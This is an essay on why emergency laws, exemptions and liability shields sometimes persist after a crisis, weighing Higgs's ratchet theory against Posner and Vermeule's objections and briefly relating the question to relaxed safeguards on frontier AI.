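# Emergency measures that outlast the crisis that justified them

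## What an emergency measure is and how it can end

An emergency measure is a law, order or practice that a government adopts because of a crisis and presents as lasting only as long as the crisis. Governments have used such measures in wars, epidemics, bank panics and campaigns against terrorism. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend some of the treaty's protections during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, requires these suspensions to be "exceptional and temporary" and the state's main aim to be a return to normal.

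Many emergency measures never go through that procedure. Binder (2025), in *Human Rights in Times of Emergency*, a report for a committee of the International Law Association, distinguishes emergencies that a state declares and notifies to an international body, those it declares only under its own law, and those it never declares. In undeclared emergencies, officials just start acting under exceptional rules. A formal declaration is therefore a poor test of whether something is an emergency measure. It is better to ask whether the crisis is the stated reason for the measure and whether the measure comes with a promise that it will not outlast the crisis. By that standard, both a curfew and an agency's decision to stop inspecting count.

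### Controls, exemptions and shields

Most writing on this subject is about emergency controls, which are measures that increase government power over people or firms. Rationing and price control are the classic wartime examples. A smaller example, from outside wartime, is the November 1979 US order that blocked Iranian government property.

A safety exemption, by contrast, frees someone from a rule that protects health, safety or the environment. For example, an American president who has declared a national emergency can waive laws on the disposal of garbage at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Many safety exemptions are waivers, in which a regulator decides not to apply or enforce a rule for a stated period.

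A liability shield is a law that limits or removes the duty to pay for harm one causes. Under the US Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, once the health secretary issues a declaration, people injured by a covered vaccine or drug mostly lose the right to sue its maker. Unlike an exemption, a shield can leave a company bound by every safety rule while protecting it from having to pay if something goes wrong.

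These measures differ in what it takes to end them. Officials can end a control by no longer enforcing it, but to end a safety exemption they have to resume work that had stopped, which requires inspectors who know the plant, laboratories that can run the tests and managers who expect the visit. Here, restoration means the return of a suspended rule to full force, with the staff and routines needed to apply it, so an exemption can end legally without restoration.

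### Five things that can happen afterwards

An emergency measure ends most quietly when it lapses because nobody renewed it. The Sedition Act of 1798 expired on 3 March 1801, the end date Congress had written into it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), a history and analysis of laws with expiry dates, cites research that found legislatures passed all the American riot acts except Connecticut's as temporary laws and let them expire after one to three years.

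Repealing an emergency measure takes a deliberate act. In 1973 a Senate special committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force in the United States, as Becky Little recounts for History.com: Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, one declared by Harry Truman, and two by Richard Nixon. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Truman had declared his in 1950 over the fighting in Korea. The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney notes in Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020) that it was later used to justify sending the military into Vietnam.

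A measure can also last for decades through repeated renewal while staying temporary in form. The emergency behind the 1979 order on Iranian property remains in effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists its latest continuation as a notice of 5 November 2025, 46 years after the declaration. Israel has kept a state of emergency in force through formal renewals since its founding in 1948, according to *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of how constitutions handle the exit from a crisis. Each renewal can be lawful, and each is again presented as temporary.

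Codification means turning a temporary measure into permanent law or regulation. During the Civil War, South Carolina's legislature passed a temporary law in 1861, as a compromise, that let the authorities impress slaves, and Gersen's sources record a permanent one in 1864. More recently, France moved the government's emergency authority into an ordinary statute. *Permanent Emergency* notes that this makes it hard to say what the pre-emergency baseline was.

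Repeated renewal can make emergency powers seem normal. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 came before Parliament for renewal many times. According to the Global Campus of Human Rights, a few members opposed the powers outright, but most accepted that the threat justified them and worked on better review and appeal procedures. The powers became more orderly and looked less exceptional. At first they covered only terrorism connected with Northern Ireland, but by 1983 an official review under Lord Jellicoe saw "little sense" in that limit.

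Finally, a measure can survive as habit after its legal basis has gone. *After the sunset*, an article on the residual effect of temporary laws, argues that such laws also change how organisations run themselves and behaviour that never depended on enforcement. It says these effects can continue after the law expires, contrary to the usual assumption. For example, a factory might reorganise its night shift around a suspended safety check. When the check becomes compulsory again, the factory might still have the same shift pattern and a supervisor who has never worked any other way, neither of which would be visible in the statute book.

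A measure can have more than one of these outcomes in turn, as in South Carolina, and sections of the same act can have different outcomes when a legislature keeps some and drops others. Whether a measure has ended therefore often depends on the date and the clause in question.

### Who has to act

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen's central observation is that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rule, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference is large because passing any bill takes time and effort.

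In the United States, passing a law requires a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature (or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto). Renewing or repealing a law has the same requirements. Suppose that a few years after a crisis, the House has turned against an emergency law that the Senate and the president still support. If the law has no sunset clause, it stays in force, because its opponents must pass a repeal and the Senate blocks them. If it has a sunset clause, the same division of opinion ends the law, because its supporters must pass a renewal and the House blocks them.

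Madison predicted at the Constitutional Convention that in doubtful cases legislators would limit a law's duration "so as to require renewal instead of repeal". In the First Congress, some members thought the Impost Act, a revenue law, didn't need an end date because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal, and Congress included one.

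Alexander Hamilton expected the Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations to force regular public votes and give the opposition regular occasions to raise the alarm. Gersen is less sure that expiry dates lead to such scrutiny. Legislators may pass a bill more readily because it is temporary, and may examine it less closely at renewal than they did the first time. People can also come to depend on a measure while it is in force. An article abstract on TaxProf Blog (2020) describes a public subsidy, adopted as a local fix for a passing problem, that grew in scope and size until it became very difficult to repeal.

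It also matters who must act to extend a measure and how much they have to do. Ireland's 2020 pandemic health law was due to end after 9 November that year unless both houses of parliament voted to continue it, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* explains. An American national emergency also expires after a year by default, but the president alone can renew it. Congress has to pass a resolution to stop him, and he can veto it, so the burden of acting is back on the opponents despite the sunset. With a waiver, the regulator who granted it usually decides whether to extend it, often without a vote. This is one reason to be careful with counts of sunset clauses. Swiney reviewed the pandemic orders of nearly 60 democracies in 2020 and found end dates in all but five countries, but virtually all the governments had already extended theirs.

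### Why persistence is hard to measure

The ratchet effect, named after the tool that turns in only one direction, is the claim that a crisis moves policy further than the return to normal moves it back. In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), the economist Robert Higgs, who developed the idea, compares government after a crisis with the level it "would have reached if the crisis had not occurred", rather than with its level before the crisis. This makes the claim harder to test, because nobody ever observes the level government would have reached.

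The estimate of a crisis's lasting effect depends on what would have happened without it. In an invented example, a government spends 20 per cent of national income before a war, 40 per cent at its height and 25 per cent some years later. Comparing before and after gives a ratchet of five points. But if an ageing population would have raised spending to 25 per cent anyway, the war had no lasting effect. If spending would otherwise have drifted down to 18 per cent, the war added seven points. Researchers still dispute how much growth to attribute to crises. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argue that long-run technological and demographic change is a more plausible cause of growing executive power than any series of emergencies. The problem also applies to a single safety rule suspended in a crisis, though it seems less severe because one can check whether the rule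 was restored. Regulators drop rules in normal times too, so they might have dropped the suspended rule anyway.

Timing is also a problem. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of regulation in the American states, found that restrictions related to COVID-19 grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021. This growth alone does not establish a ratchet, which also requires that restrictions fail to come down after the crisis, because the pandemic was still going on in 2021.

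Selection bias is a separate problem, and probably the one that most misleads casual readers. People remember the measures that lasted. Egypt's state of emergency ran from 1981 to 2012 and Algeria's from 1992 to 2011, so both appear in articles about emergency powers, while hardly anyone writes about a riot act that expired after two years. We cannot estimate what share of emergency measures last from a list of measures chosen because they lasted.

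Even an accurate count of every measure in force today would overstate how often emergency measures last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government adopts ten emergency measures every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts thirty. After thirty years, nine short measures and thirty long ones are in force on any given day. More than three quarters of the measures in force are long-lived, although nine in ten of those adopted ended on time. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing everything a government adopted in a given crisis and following each measure forward. This is feasible for declared emergencies with public records, but there may be no starting list for undeclared ones or for a quiet decision not to enforce a rule.

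Even if a researcher shows that a measure outlasted its crisis and would not exist without it, the measure may have lasted because it works, so whether anything went wrong remains open. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, use the example of airline security. Before September 2001, security procedures assumed that hijackers did not want to die and could not fly the aircraft. The attacks disproved both assumptions and showed that stricter screening was worth more than anyone had thought. Posner and Vermeule also credit the Depression with social security and labour regulation, and the Civil War with emancipation. Similarly, a regulator who waives a rule in a hurry may discover that the rule was protecting nobody.

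Their examples also have a selection problem, since they chose reforms that most readers now approve of. The law professor Mark Tushnet, to whom they were replying, had offered a less flattering explanation for the same pattern, which was that some officials wanted the new powers all along and the crisis removed the political obstacles. Learning and opportunism both leave a law in place after its emergency ends, so telling them apart requires knowing what evidence the people who kept the measure had, and whether they would have adopted it from scratch once the danger had passed.

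The question is why some emergency measures end while others stay, and whether the same explanation fits both emergency controls and safety exemptions. This now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because a government or a company might relax a safeguard on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, during a geopolitical emergency. An AI safeguard is a rule, test, technical limit or halt condition meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001), a newspaper article published a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, argues that crises repeatedly shift government onto a higher trend line and leave it there. Posner and Vermeule deny that any general ratchet exists, and attribute lasting change to slower forces or to real improvements in policy. A third view is that whether a measure lasts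 depends mainly on how it is written and who must act to keep it. This is in line with the warning in *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) that without careful precautions emergency measures "have a habit of continuing well beyond their time of necessity".

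## The view that every emergency leaves something behind

Higgs himself gave the fullest statement of the ratchet effect. Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, drew it as a graph with five stages, and he used the same scheme in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He studied the growth of American government in the twentieth century, above all during the two world wars and the Great Depression. He argues that after a crisis, governments give back too little of the power they took to return to the path they were on. He doesn't claim that they keep every power they take, or that crises explain all of the growth.

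### From normal growth to a higher path

The graph plots the size of government against time, on a logarithmic scale, so that a constant growth rate appears as a straight line. Government is already growing before the crisis. It then jumps (expansion), levels off (maturity), shrinks (retrenchment) and returns to its normal growth rate. A ratchet has occurred if government stops shrinking while it is still larger than it would have been by then at the old growth rate, and if the gap lasts for a long time.

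Some invented figures show how much depends on that last condition. Suppose an index of government size stands at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year. During a six-year crisis it rises to 180, then drops to 120 by the end. Without the crisis it would have reached about 113, so the crisis has left government about 7 per cent larger. If growth then resumes at 2 per cent, government stays 7 per cent larger indefinitely. If growth resumes at 1.5 per cent, after about thirteen years government is no larger than it would have been without the crisis, and the increase was temporary. Higgs calls the assumption about growth after the crisis critical, but his graph is only schematic, and nobody has computed the ideal index on its vertical axis.

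In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) argues that organised opponents block or weaken most large proposals in normal times. Meanwhile, lobbies and officials refine their plans and get the public used to them. Much of what a government adopts in a crisis was therefore proposed before it began. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly provisions the Justice Department had long wanted, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 as mostly subsidy schemes farm lobbies had long wanted.

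In a crisis, a frightened public demands that the government "do something", usually without much idea of what. Groups that normally obstruct each other let their rivals' favourite measures through. Acting quickly gives an advantage to the president and the few people who can reach him.

Higgs hypothesized in 1985 that governments respond to emergencies with new powers, instead of just spending more, because those powers hide part of the cost. A government that needs soldiers and steel could raise taxes and buy both at the market price, but tax bills are easy to add up, and support for even a popular war falls as people see what it costs. Under conscription, price control and compulsory allocation of materials, draftees and suppliers bear part of the cost by receiving less than a free market would pay them. He allowed that in a very large war no feasible tax might raise enough to pay everyone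 in full.

During the maturity stage, managers patch the emergency programmes and try to entrench them, while everyone else adapts. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s saw the draft, like being killed by a drunk driver, as a bad thing that sometimes happened, and they didn't organise against it.

Retrenchment starts when people no longer see a reason for the burdens of the emergency. Those who gained from it then have to defend their position, and they can survive by finding a new mission. Two American agencies from the First World War did this, and a researcher who looked only for surviving wartime tasks would miss both. The War Finance Corporation had steered capital to priority industries during the war, and after the armistice its managers moved into financing exports, especially farm exports. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, which built merchant ships for the war, kept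 building them afterward and then became a government-owned shipping line under an act of 1920.

### What keeps government at the new level

Part of Higgs's explanation is ordinary interest-group politics. A crisis creates or strengthens what political scientists call iron triangles, each made up of the legislative committees that fund a programme, the agency that runs it and the private parties that profit from it. All three have a lot to lose if the programme ends, while the cost of keeping it is spread thinly over everyone else. Higgs adds that people fight harder to keep a benefit than they would have fought to get it.

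Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, builds on this part of the theory, using the economist Richard Wagner's approach to society as a system of interacting parts. She argues that people with something to protect hold on to the "rents and privileges" of a crisis period by blending self-interest with moral argument. A rent is income above what open competition would have paid them. A hypothetical firm with an emergency contract for protective masks, for example, would ask for renewal in the name of national resilience, and its managers might sincerely believe that argument. Novak also argues that political actors help to produce the crises that then justify larger government. This is plausible, but it makes the ratchet harder to test. A before-and-after comparison treats the crisis as a shock from outside. If people who wanted more government helped to cause the crisis, growth that they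 might have achieved anyway would be attributed to it.

Higgs himself thought in 1985 that agencies and their clients explained only part of the pattern. They don't account for changes in how judges read the Constitution, or for why so few ambitious politicians make a career of exposing programmes that benefit a few at everyone's expense. He suspected that most voters tolerate whatever the government is already doing.

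The courts matter to Higgs because their decisions are so hard to reverse. His 2009 ranking of what a crisis can leave behind runs from new officials, the weakest, through new policies, agencies and statutes to new court decisions, the strongest, especially those of the Supreme Court. In 1916 Congress passed the Adamson Act to prevent a national rail strike. The act nominally dealt with the eight-hour day, but in effect it imposed higher wages on the interstate railways. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four, and in 1934 the Court's majority relied on that ruling when it upheld Minnesota's Depression moratorium on foreclosures. According to Higgs, Supreme Court decisions from the First World War on rent control and conscription also still carry legal weight, so a wartime law can lapse and still leave later governments with more room to act.

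Higgs thinks the most important mechanism is a change in what people believe government may do. He compares it with technological change. Manufacturers who use a lot of machinery get better at using it, which gives them a reason to use more. Officials who run a controlled economy likewise get better at running it, while hardly anyone learns how the market would have coped. Citizens learn that rationing didn't end elections or freedom of worship, and the people who had predicted otherwise lose credibility.

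One of Higgs's cases is the gold standard. In the 1890s President Cleveland's administration lost much political support by keeping the dollar tied to gold. In 1917 Congress gave the president power to restrict dealings in gold as a war measure. Franklin Roosevelt used the same 1917 act to close the banks in March 1933, the first in a series of steps that took the country off gold permanently. Higgs hypothesizes that many influential people accepted the break more easily because they had lived through the wartime restrictions.

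In another case, the War Labor Board of the First World War supported workers' right to organise and bargain collectively. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 contained virtually identical provisions, and when the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, Congress put the provisions into the National Labor Relations Act. The resemblance is good evidence that the drafters of the 1930s had the wartime policy in mind, but weaker evidence that their laws depended on it, since a country with mass unemployment might have passed a similar law without any precedent. Higgs presented both cases as questions for historians to settle in the archives, and listed the papers and hearings to read.

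### Why Higgs counts powers as well as spending

In his encyclopedia article on the growth of government for Econlib, an economics website, Higgs distinguishes between government's size, scope and power. Size is what the government spends, taxes and employs. Scope is the number of matters it tries to influence or control, and power is its authority and capacity to use coercion effectively. The Social Security Act of 1935 increased scope and power immediately but had no major effect on federal spending for two decades, so the budget of 1940 would have shown little sign of the change.

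In 1939, federal spending equalled only 10 per cent of national product, according to an article published by FEE, a free-market foundation, but federal regulation already extended to farm production, farm marketing and labour relations.

Higgs has complained for years that other economists treat his thesis as a claim about spending and reject it when spending returns to trend. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he gives an example of what spending data leave out. A biography of Henry Stimson, who ran the US War Department from 1940 to 1945, describes how wartime service gave a generation of well-educated Americans a taste for power, along with "contacts, attitudes and beliefs" that they took back to their law offices and classrooms. Many of those who had worked for or with Stimson went on to direct American policy in the Cold War.

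He is surely right that spending alone is a poor measure. But the wider definition is harder to test, because we have no agreed scale for scope or power, let alone for belief. If spending falls back after a crisis, someone who holds the thesis can usually find a statute, a precedent or a veteran official that remained. This doesn't make the thesis wrong, but it means the tests below examine only parts of it.

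### What the statistical tests found

The best-known version of the idea that does concern spending is older than Higgs's work. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that British public spending had risen in steps during the world wars, a pattern they called the displacement effect. In settled times, they said, people's rough idea of how much tax is tolerable holds spending down even when the government would like to do more. A war raises the tolerable level. When military spending falls afterwards, taxes fall by less, and civilian programmes absorb the difference. War also exposes social problems that governments had neglected. The displacement effect only requires people to get used to higher taxes, not to change their minds about the proper role of government.

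Rasler and Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*, looked for such steps in long series of spending and tax revenue: British figures from 1700 to 1980, American from 1792 to 1980, French from 1815 to 1979 and Japanese from 1878 to 1980. They used Box-Tiao intervention models, which separate the ordinary movement of a series from the effect of an event whose date is known. In the simplest version, an abrupt and permanent effect looks like this:

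y(t) = N(t) + ω·S(t)

Here y is spending in year t, N is its ordinary movement estimated from its past values, S is 0 before the war and 1 from then on, and ω is the size of the jump. To model a temporary effect, the analyst replaces the lasting step with a single pulse that fades. If the effect is 10 in the first year and halves each year, it is 5 in the second year and 2.5 in the third, and spending gradually returns to where it would have been without the war.

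Rasler and Thompson found that global wars, the most intensive and extensive wars, tended to have abrupt and permanent effects, while most other wars between states had temporary effects. The permanent jumps appeared in civilian as well as military spending, as Peacock and Wiseman would expect. They also appeared before 1900, which fits a little awkwardly with Higgs's account, since he dates the ideological conditions for the full ratchet in the United States to the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century. This timing suggests that the fiscal part of the ratchet can occur without those conditions.

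This is good evidence that very large wars left spending higher, although Rasler and Thompson say that their findings don't hold everywhere. There have been only a handful of global wars since 1700, and the largest coincided with other upheavals, including wider voting rights and the Depression, whose effects the model can't fully separate from those of the fighting. Most ordinary wars had no permanent effect by this measure, which counts against the strongest version of the thesis, that every emergency leaves something behind.

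Higgs's distinction between size and scope has better support in *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015), which followed many countries over time and compared the changes that came with every war from 1965 to 2010. The paper tested Higgs against the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1982 that a war can break up entrenched interest groups and so open the way to freer markets. In its data, wars permanently expanded the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. A researcher with only the spending figures would have concluded that there was no general ratchet. The data leave out the world wars, however, and can't show whether regulation stayed because of agencies, courts or beliefs.

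With COVID-19, Higgs could make a prediction before the outcome was known. In spring 2020, he and a co-author wrote in *Past Crises Have Ratcheted Up Leviathan. The COVID-19 Pandemic Will Too* that no one had started with an exit strategy. They asked whether quarantining millions of people, or paying the whole population without a means test, would become precedents.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of American state regulation, claims to document this ratchet. It introduces annual counts of regulatory restrictions in each state. The abstract gives the period as 2018 to 2020, but the reported growth rates run to 2021. The counts seem to measure something real, since they predict which states issued stay-at-home orders and closed non-essential businesses. States that the study classes as Democratic account for most of the growth in COVID-19 restrictions,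 and differences in income and demographics don't explain the party gap.

The data stop too early to show any retrenchment, and they begin only in 2018, which leaves at most two years of normal growth for projecting what would have happened without the crisis. All the states faced the same pandemic, so if their responses differed this much by party, the crisis alone didn't determine how many new rules they made.

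### Was government growing anyway?

The economist Tyler Cowen made the sharpest version of this objection, using Sweden as his example. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet it ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2014) that he had rejected Higgs's theory because of this example, until he saw the Swedish budget figures. Sweden armed heavily to protect its neutrality, and the Second World War raised the government's share of national product there by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Caplan concluded that Sweden had experienced the wartime crisis even though it didn't fight.

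Cowen answered in the comments that the figures supported his view, because Sweden's spending returned to its earlier long-run trend after the war. Caplan replied that the trend had changed in the 1930s and that only some of the wartime increase had gone away. Another reader pointed out that the answer depends on where one starts the trend line, which seems right. Higgs joined in only to object that the discussion had little to do with his claim.

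The figures in Higgs's own encyclopedia article for Econlib cover a longer period. They give government spending as a percentage of gross domestic product:

| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
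| France | 17.0 | 27.6 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 46.1 | 55.0 |
| Germany | 14.8 | 25.0 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Japan | 8.3 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 35.9 |

The ratchet fits the First World War well but the Second World War badly. Between 1913 and 1920, spending rose sharply in all the countries that fought and barely moved in Sweden. Between 1937 and 1960, it rose by 14.5 percentage points in neutral Sweden, by 7.3 in the United States and by only 2.2 in Britain, and it fell in Germany and Japan. 1937 is a poor starting point, because several of these governments were already rearming. The largest rise in the table came in Sweden between 1960 and 1980, when the share nearly doubled in peacetime.

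Higgs's simplest reply is that he never denied the trend. Government is already growing in the first stage of his graph, and he credits much of the long-run growth to industrialisation, the growth of cities, the spread of voting rights and the rise of collectivist ideas. In his account, the ratchet adds to the growth from these causes.

He argues more boldly that trends and crises can't be separated, because "the long run, after all, is nothing more than a series of short runs". Each crisis changes the conditions in which the slower forces operate. High taxes during the world wars, for example, may have accustomed people to the rates that later paid for the welfare state. If so, the peacetime growth that critics cite against him is partly a delayed effect of war, and without crises the trend might have flattened out.

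This could be true, and something like it probably happened with wartime income taxes. But it is very hard to check, because a steady trend after a war now counts as evidence for the theory as much as a sudden jump does. Higgs also counts the political turbulence in America between the early 1960s and the early 1970s as a crisis, and partly attributes Medicare and much environmental regulation to it. With so broad a definition, few decades of the century are without a crisis, and almost any growth in government will fall close to one. The thesis is most convincing where Higgs can trace a particular power from one emergency to the next, as with the 1917 act and the closing of the banks. It is much less convincing as a general account of why governments are large, and Posner and Vermeule reject it altogether.

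### What follows for a suspended safety rule

Higgs built his ratchet theory to explain why governments gain powers and keep them. Safety exemptions loosen government control, so applying the ratchet to them is an inference, and the theory gives reasons to expect opposite results.

Interest-group politics suggests that the exemption would last. A suspended rule saves money for a small number of firms, which know exactly how much they save, while the added risk falls on a large number of people who may never hear about it. By Higgs's reasoning, the firms would fight harder to keep the exemption than they had fought to get it. The officials who granted it would have their own judgement to defend, and Novak would expect both firms and officials to speak of the national interest. If a year passed without an accident, many people would conclude from experience that the rule had been unnecessary,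 although a year is far too short to judge a rule meant to prevent something that happens once in fifty years. The exemption would also hide costs, because a government that wants faster production can lift a safety rule instead of paying openly, and the risk to workers and neighbours appears in no budget.

The ideological part of the theory suggests that the suspended rule would come back. Higgs thinks that crises leave the public more willing to let government regulate, and O'Reilly and Powell found that regulation expanded after wars. Such a public should want its safety rules restored and perhaps new ones added. Whether an exemption lasts would then depend on whether voters notice it, because public opinion can't restore a rule that hardly anyone knows is suspended.

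Higgs notes that regulators can gut a rule through "benign neglect of enforcement" while it remains formally in force. He places this among the effects of new personnel, the weakest item in his ranking, because the next officials can start enforcing the rule again. That may be too optimistic for a safety rule if the inspectors have left in the meantime.

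## The view that there is no general ratchet

Civil liberties lawyers have a narrower version of the ratchet than Higgs's. They hold that each emergency removes some constitutional protection and that not all of it comes back. Posner and Vermeule, who both taught law at the University of Chicago, argued against this version in their 2003 article and again in a book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007).

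Posner and Vermeule disputed the ratchet as part of a defense of judicial deference in wartime, when American courts have usually let the president and Congress do more than they would allow in peacetime. Their opponents said deferential judges overlook that frightened governments make bad policy and that the powers they take stay after the fear has gone. If the powers do stay, a judge who upholds a wartime detention order is also helping to decide what governments may do in the next peace. Posner and Vermeule replied that the idea of a ratchet is unclear, that nobody has shown a mechanism for it, that people don't simply adapt to losing their liberties, and that a lasting change may be a good one.

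### What is supposed to move in one direction?

Popular statements of the claim include no exceptions. The journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote of the American government's proposals after terrorist attacks that "it never goes in the other direction". Crooked Timber (2010), an academic blog, quoted him and agreed that policy ratchets were quite common, but its author had not seen a fully satisfactory analysis of them.

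One problem is that more executive power does not necessarily mean less liberty. The presidency can gain power over a century in which individual rights also grow, and Posner and Vermeule complain that ratchet theorists ignore that possibility.

Taken literally, the theory also predicts too great a loss of liberty. *Terror in the Balance* identifies six periods of emergency in American history. If each had permanently removed a tenth of the liberties Americans had at the founding, 40 per cent would now remain, and four more emergencies would leave none. Hardly anyone believes this about a country that allowed slavery at its founding. A defender can say instead that each emergency removes a tenth of whatever is left, in which case about 53 per cent remains after six and the total never reaches zero. Or perhaps liberty grows between emergencies for other reasons and each crisis sets it back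 a little. That is plausible, but it again requires comparing actual events with what would have happened without the crises, which nobody can observe.

A ratchet could also work in favour of liberty. Governments have often widened the right to vote during or after wars, because soldiers could argue that anyone who had to fight should be able to vote, and the right is hard to take back once granted. Posner and Vermeule considered an optimistic theory of this kind and rejected it along with the pessimistic one. They say that any long-run growth in individual rights wasn't the result of a ratchet either. Someone who collected only cases of wartime voting reform could make the optimistic theory look well supported.

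### The missing catch

In a mechanical ratchet, a catch lets the wheel turn forward and stops it turning back. Posner and Vermeule say the political theory has no equivalent mechanism that lets executive power rise in an emergency and then prevents it from falling. A legislature that grants a power can withdraw it, and judges can push back too. Lawson observes in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times* (2007) that American courts have largely deferred while a crisis was acute and asserted themselves once the immediate danger had passed.

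Even the initial expansion of executive power may be less reliable than critics assume. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, traced three anti-terrorism laws through Congress and the British Parliament, and found that each time the executive got substantially less than it had requested. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised force against those responsible and those who had harboured them. Congressional leaders refused the White House's requests for authority to pre-empt "any future acts of terrorism or aggression" and for standing permission to appropriate whatever sums the president thought necessary to fight terrorism. Minutes before the vote, Senate leaders also refused to add words expressly authorising military force inside the United States.

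Vermeule argues that urgency and fear help a government's opponents as well as the government, because a president who needs a bill quickly has to bargain for it. The Bush administration's first draft of what became the Patriot Act would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without judicial review. The House Judiciary Committee, which had a Republican majority, refused to work on the bill. The final act allowed seven days' detention and added a right to judicial review. In Britain, Tony Blair's government tried in November 2005 to raise the maximum detention of terrorism suspects from fourteen days to ninety, and lost in the House of Commons.

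This is good evidence against the idea that frightened legislatures give governments whatever powers they ask for. He admits that the sample is small, and the requests were partly opening bids. The evidence also covers only what governments obtain in a crisis, and the Patriot Act is a difficult case for him on what they keep afterwards. House Republicans insisted on expiry dates for many of the more controversial provisions, over vehement objections from the president's negotiators, and these provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005. After several extensions, Congress modified them slightly, made most of them permanent and gave two a new expiry date in 2009.

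### Whether people get used to it

A ratchet can occur without a legal barrier to reversal if people no longer want to go back. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to whatever is available. Someone who has shown an identity card at every railway station for ten years may stop minding, and later have trouble remembering that anyone objected.

Posner and Vermeule think the ratchet theory makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of the people who consent to new powers. If citizens know that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, they can refuse them or demand an end date. House Republicans demanded one for parts of the Patriot Act in 2001, which suggests that at least some legislators foresee the danger. But Congress later made most of those provisions permanent, so foreseeing the danger may not be enough to prevent it.

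A year later Posner and Vermeule used the idea of adaptive preferences to support their own view. They argued that an emergency can free people from preferences formed under an unjust arrangement. During the Second World War, the government encouraged women to take jobs in crucial industries, with massive consequences for relations between the sexes after the war. Posner and Vermeule accept that preferences can adapt to circumstances, and deny only that emergencies always make people more willing to accept less freedom. Higgs feared that people would adapt in that direction, and his memory of young men who took the draft for granted is an example. Finding out which kind of adaptation is more common would require surveying the same people before, during and long after an emergency.

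### When a lasting change is an improvement

A ratchet prevents a return to the old position, which is a loss only if that position was worth returning to. Lawson gives the example of a law firm that courts punish 25 per cent more often than they did the year before. The firm may be out of control, or it may have been too timid before and now be serving its clients better. We can't tell which without knowing whether the earlier rate was right and whether anything relevant has changed. Similarly, anyone who calls a restriction excessive because it is tighter than before the crisis has to defend the earlier balance.

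In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, Mark Tushnet (2004) agreed that the evidence for ratchets was weak. He pointed instead to opportunism by officials who had wanted the new powers all along. He argued that these officials can use people's fear to build support for their plans and are likely to exaggerate the threat while doing so.

In reply, Posner and Vermeule accepted that emergencies widen what is politically possible, but disputed that the results tend to be bad. They said that politicians also use tricks in normal times, and that there is no reason to expect worse motives in a crisis. Fear may also make people pay more attention to public affairs and notice dangers they had ignored. Their examples of good results include emancipation, the labour laws of the Depression, and decolonisation, which often followed wars in which subject peoples had demanded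 autonomy in return for their help. They also argued that elites who need taxes and public support for a war have to make concessions to everyone else.

These examples show that emergencies can lead to good reforms, but many of them provide little evidence about temporary measures. Congress never presented Social Security as a temporary response to the Depression, and nobody presented American women's right to vote as a temporary response to the First World War. The examples are also compatible with Tushnet's worry about officials who exploit a crisis, because officials can do so in pursuit of good reforms.

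Their argument about information explains why a measure that really was meant to be temporary might deserve to stay. Suppose, with invented figures, that airport screening costs $1 billion a year and would prevent one hijacking every ten years. If officials expect a hijacking to cost $200 million, screening saves $20 million a year and isn't worth it. After an attack that costs $30 billion, they may conclude that the same screening would save $3 billion a year. After the sense of crisis fades, they still know how much damage a hijacking can do, so they have a good reason to keep the screening.

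Officials can also learn from the emergency measure itself. When American regulators relaxed telehealth rules during COVID-19, they could see how remote appointments worked. If officials kept a measure because of what they learned, they should be willing to drop it when later evidence goes against it. An opportunist would keep it anyway and look for new uses. But some measures produce hardly any evidence. A decade without hijackings might mean that screening works, or that nobody tried. Officials can then easily claim to have learned that a measure was necessary, and outsiders can't check whether that's true.

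### What the critics answered

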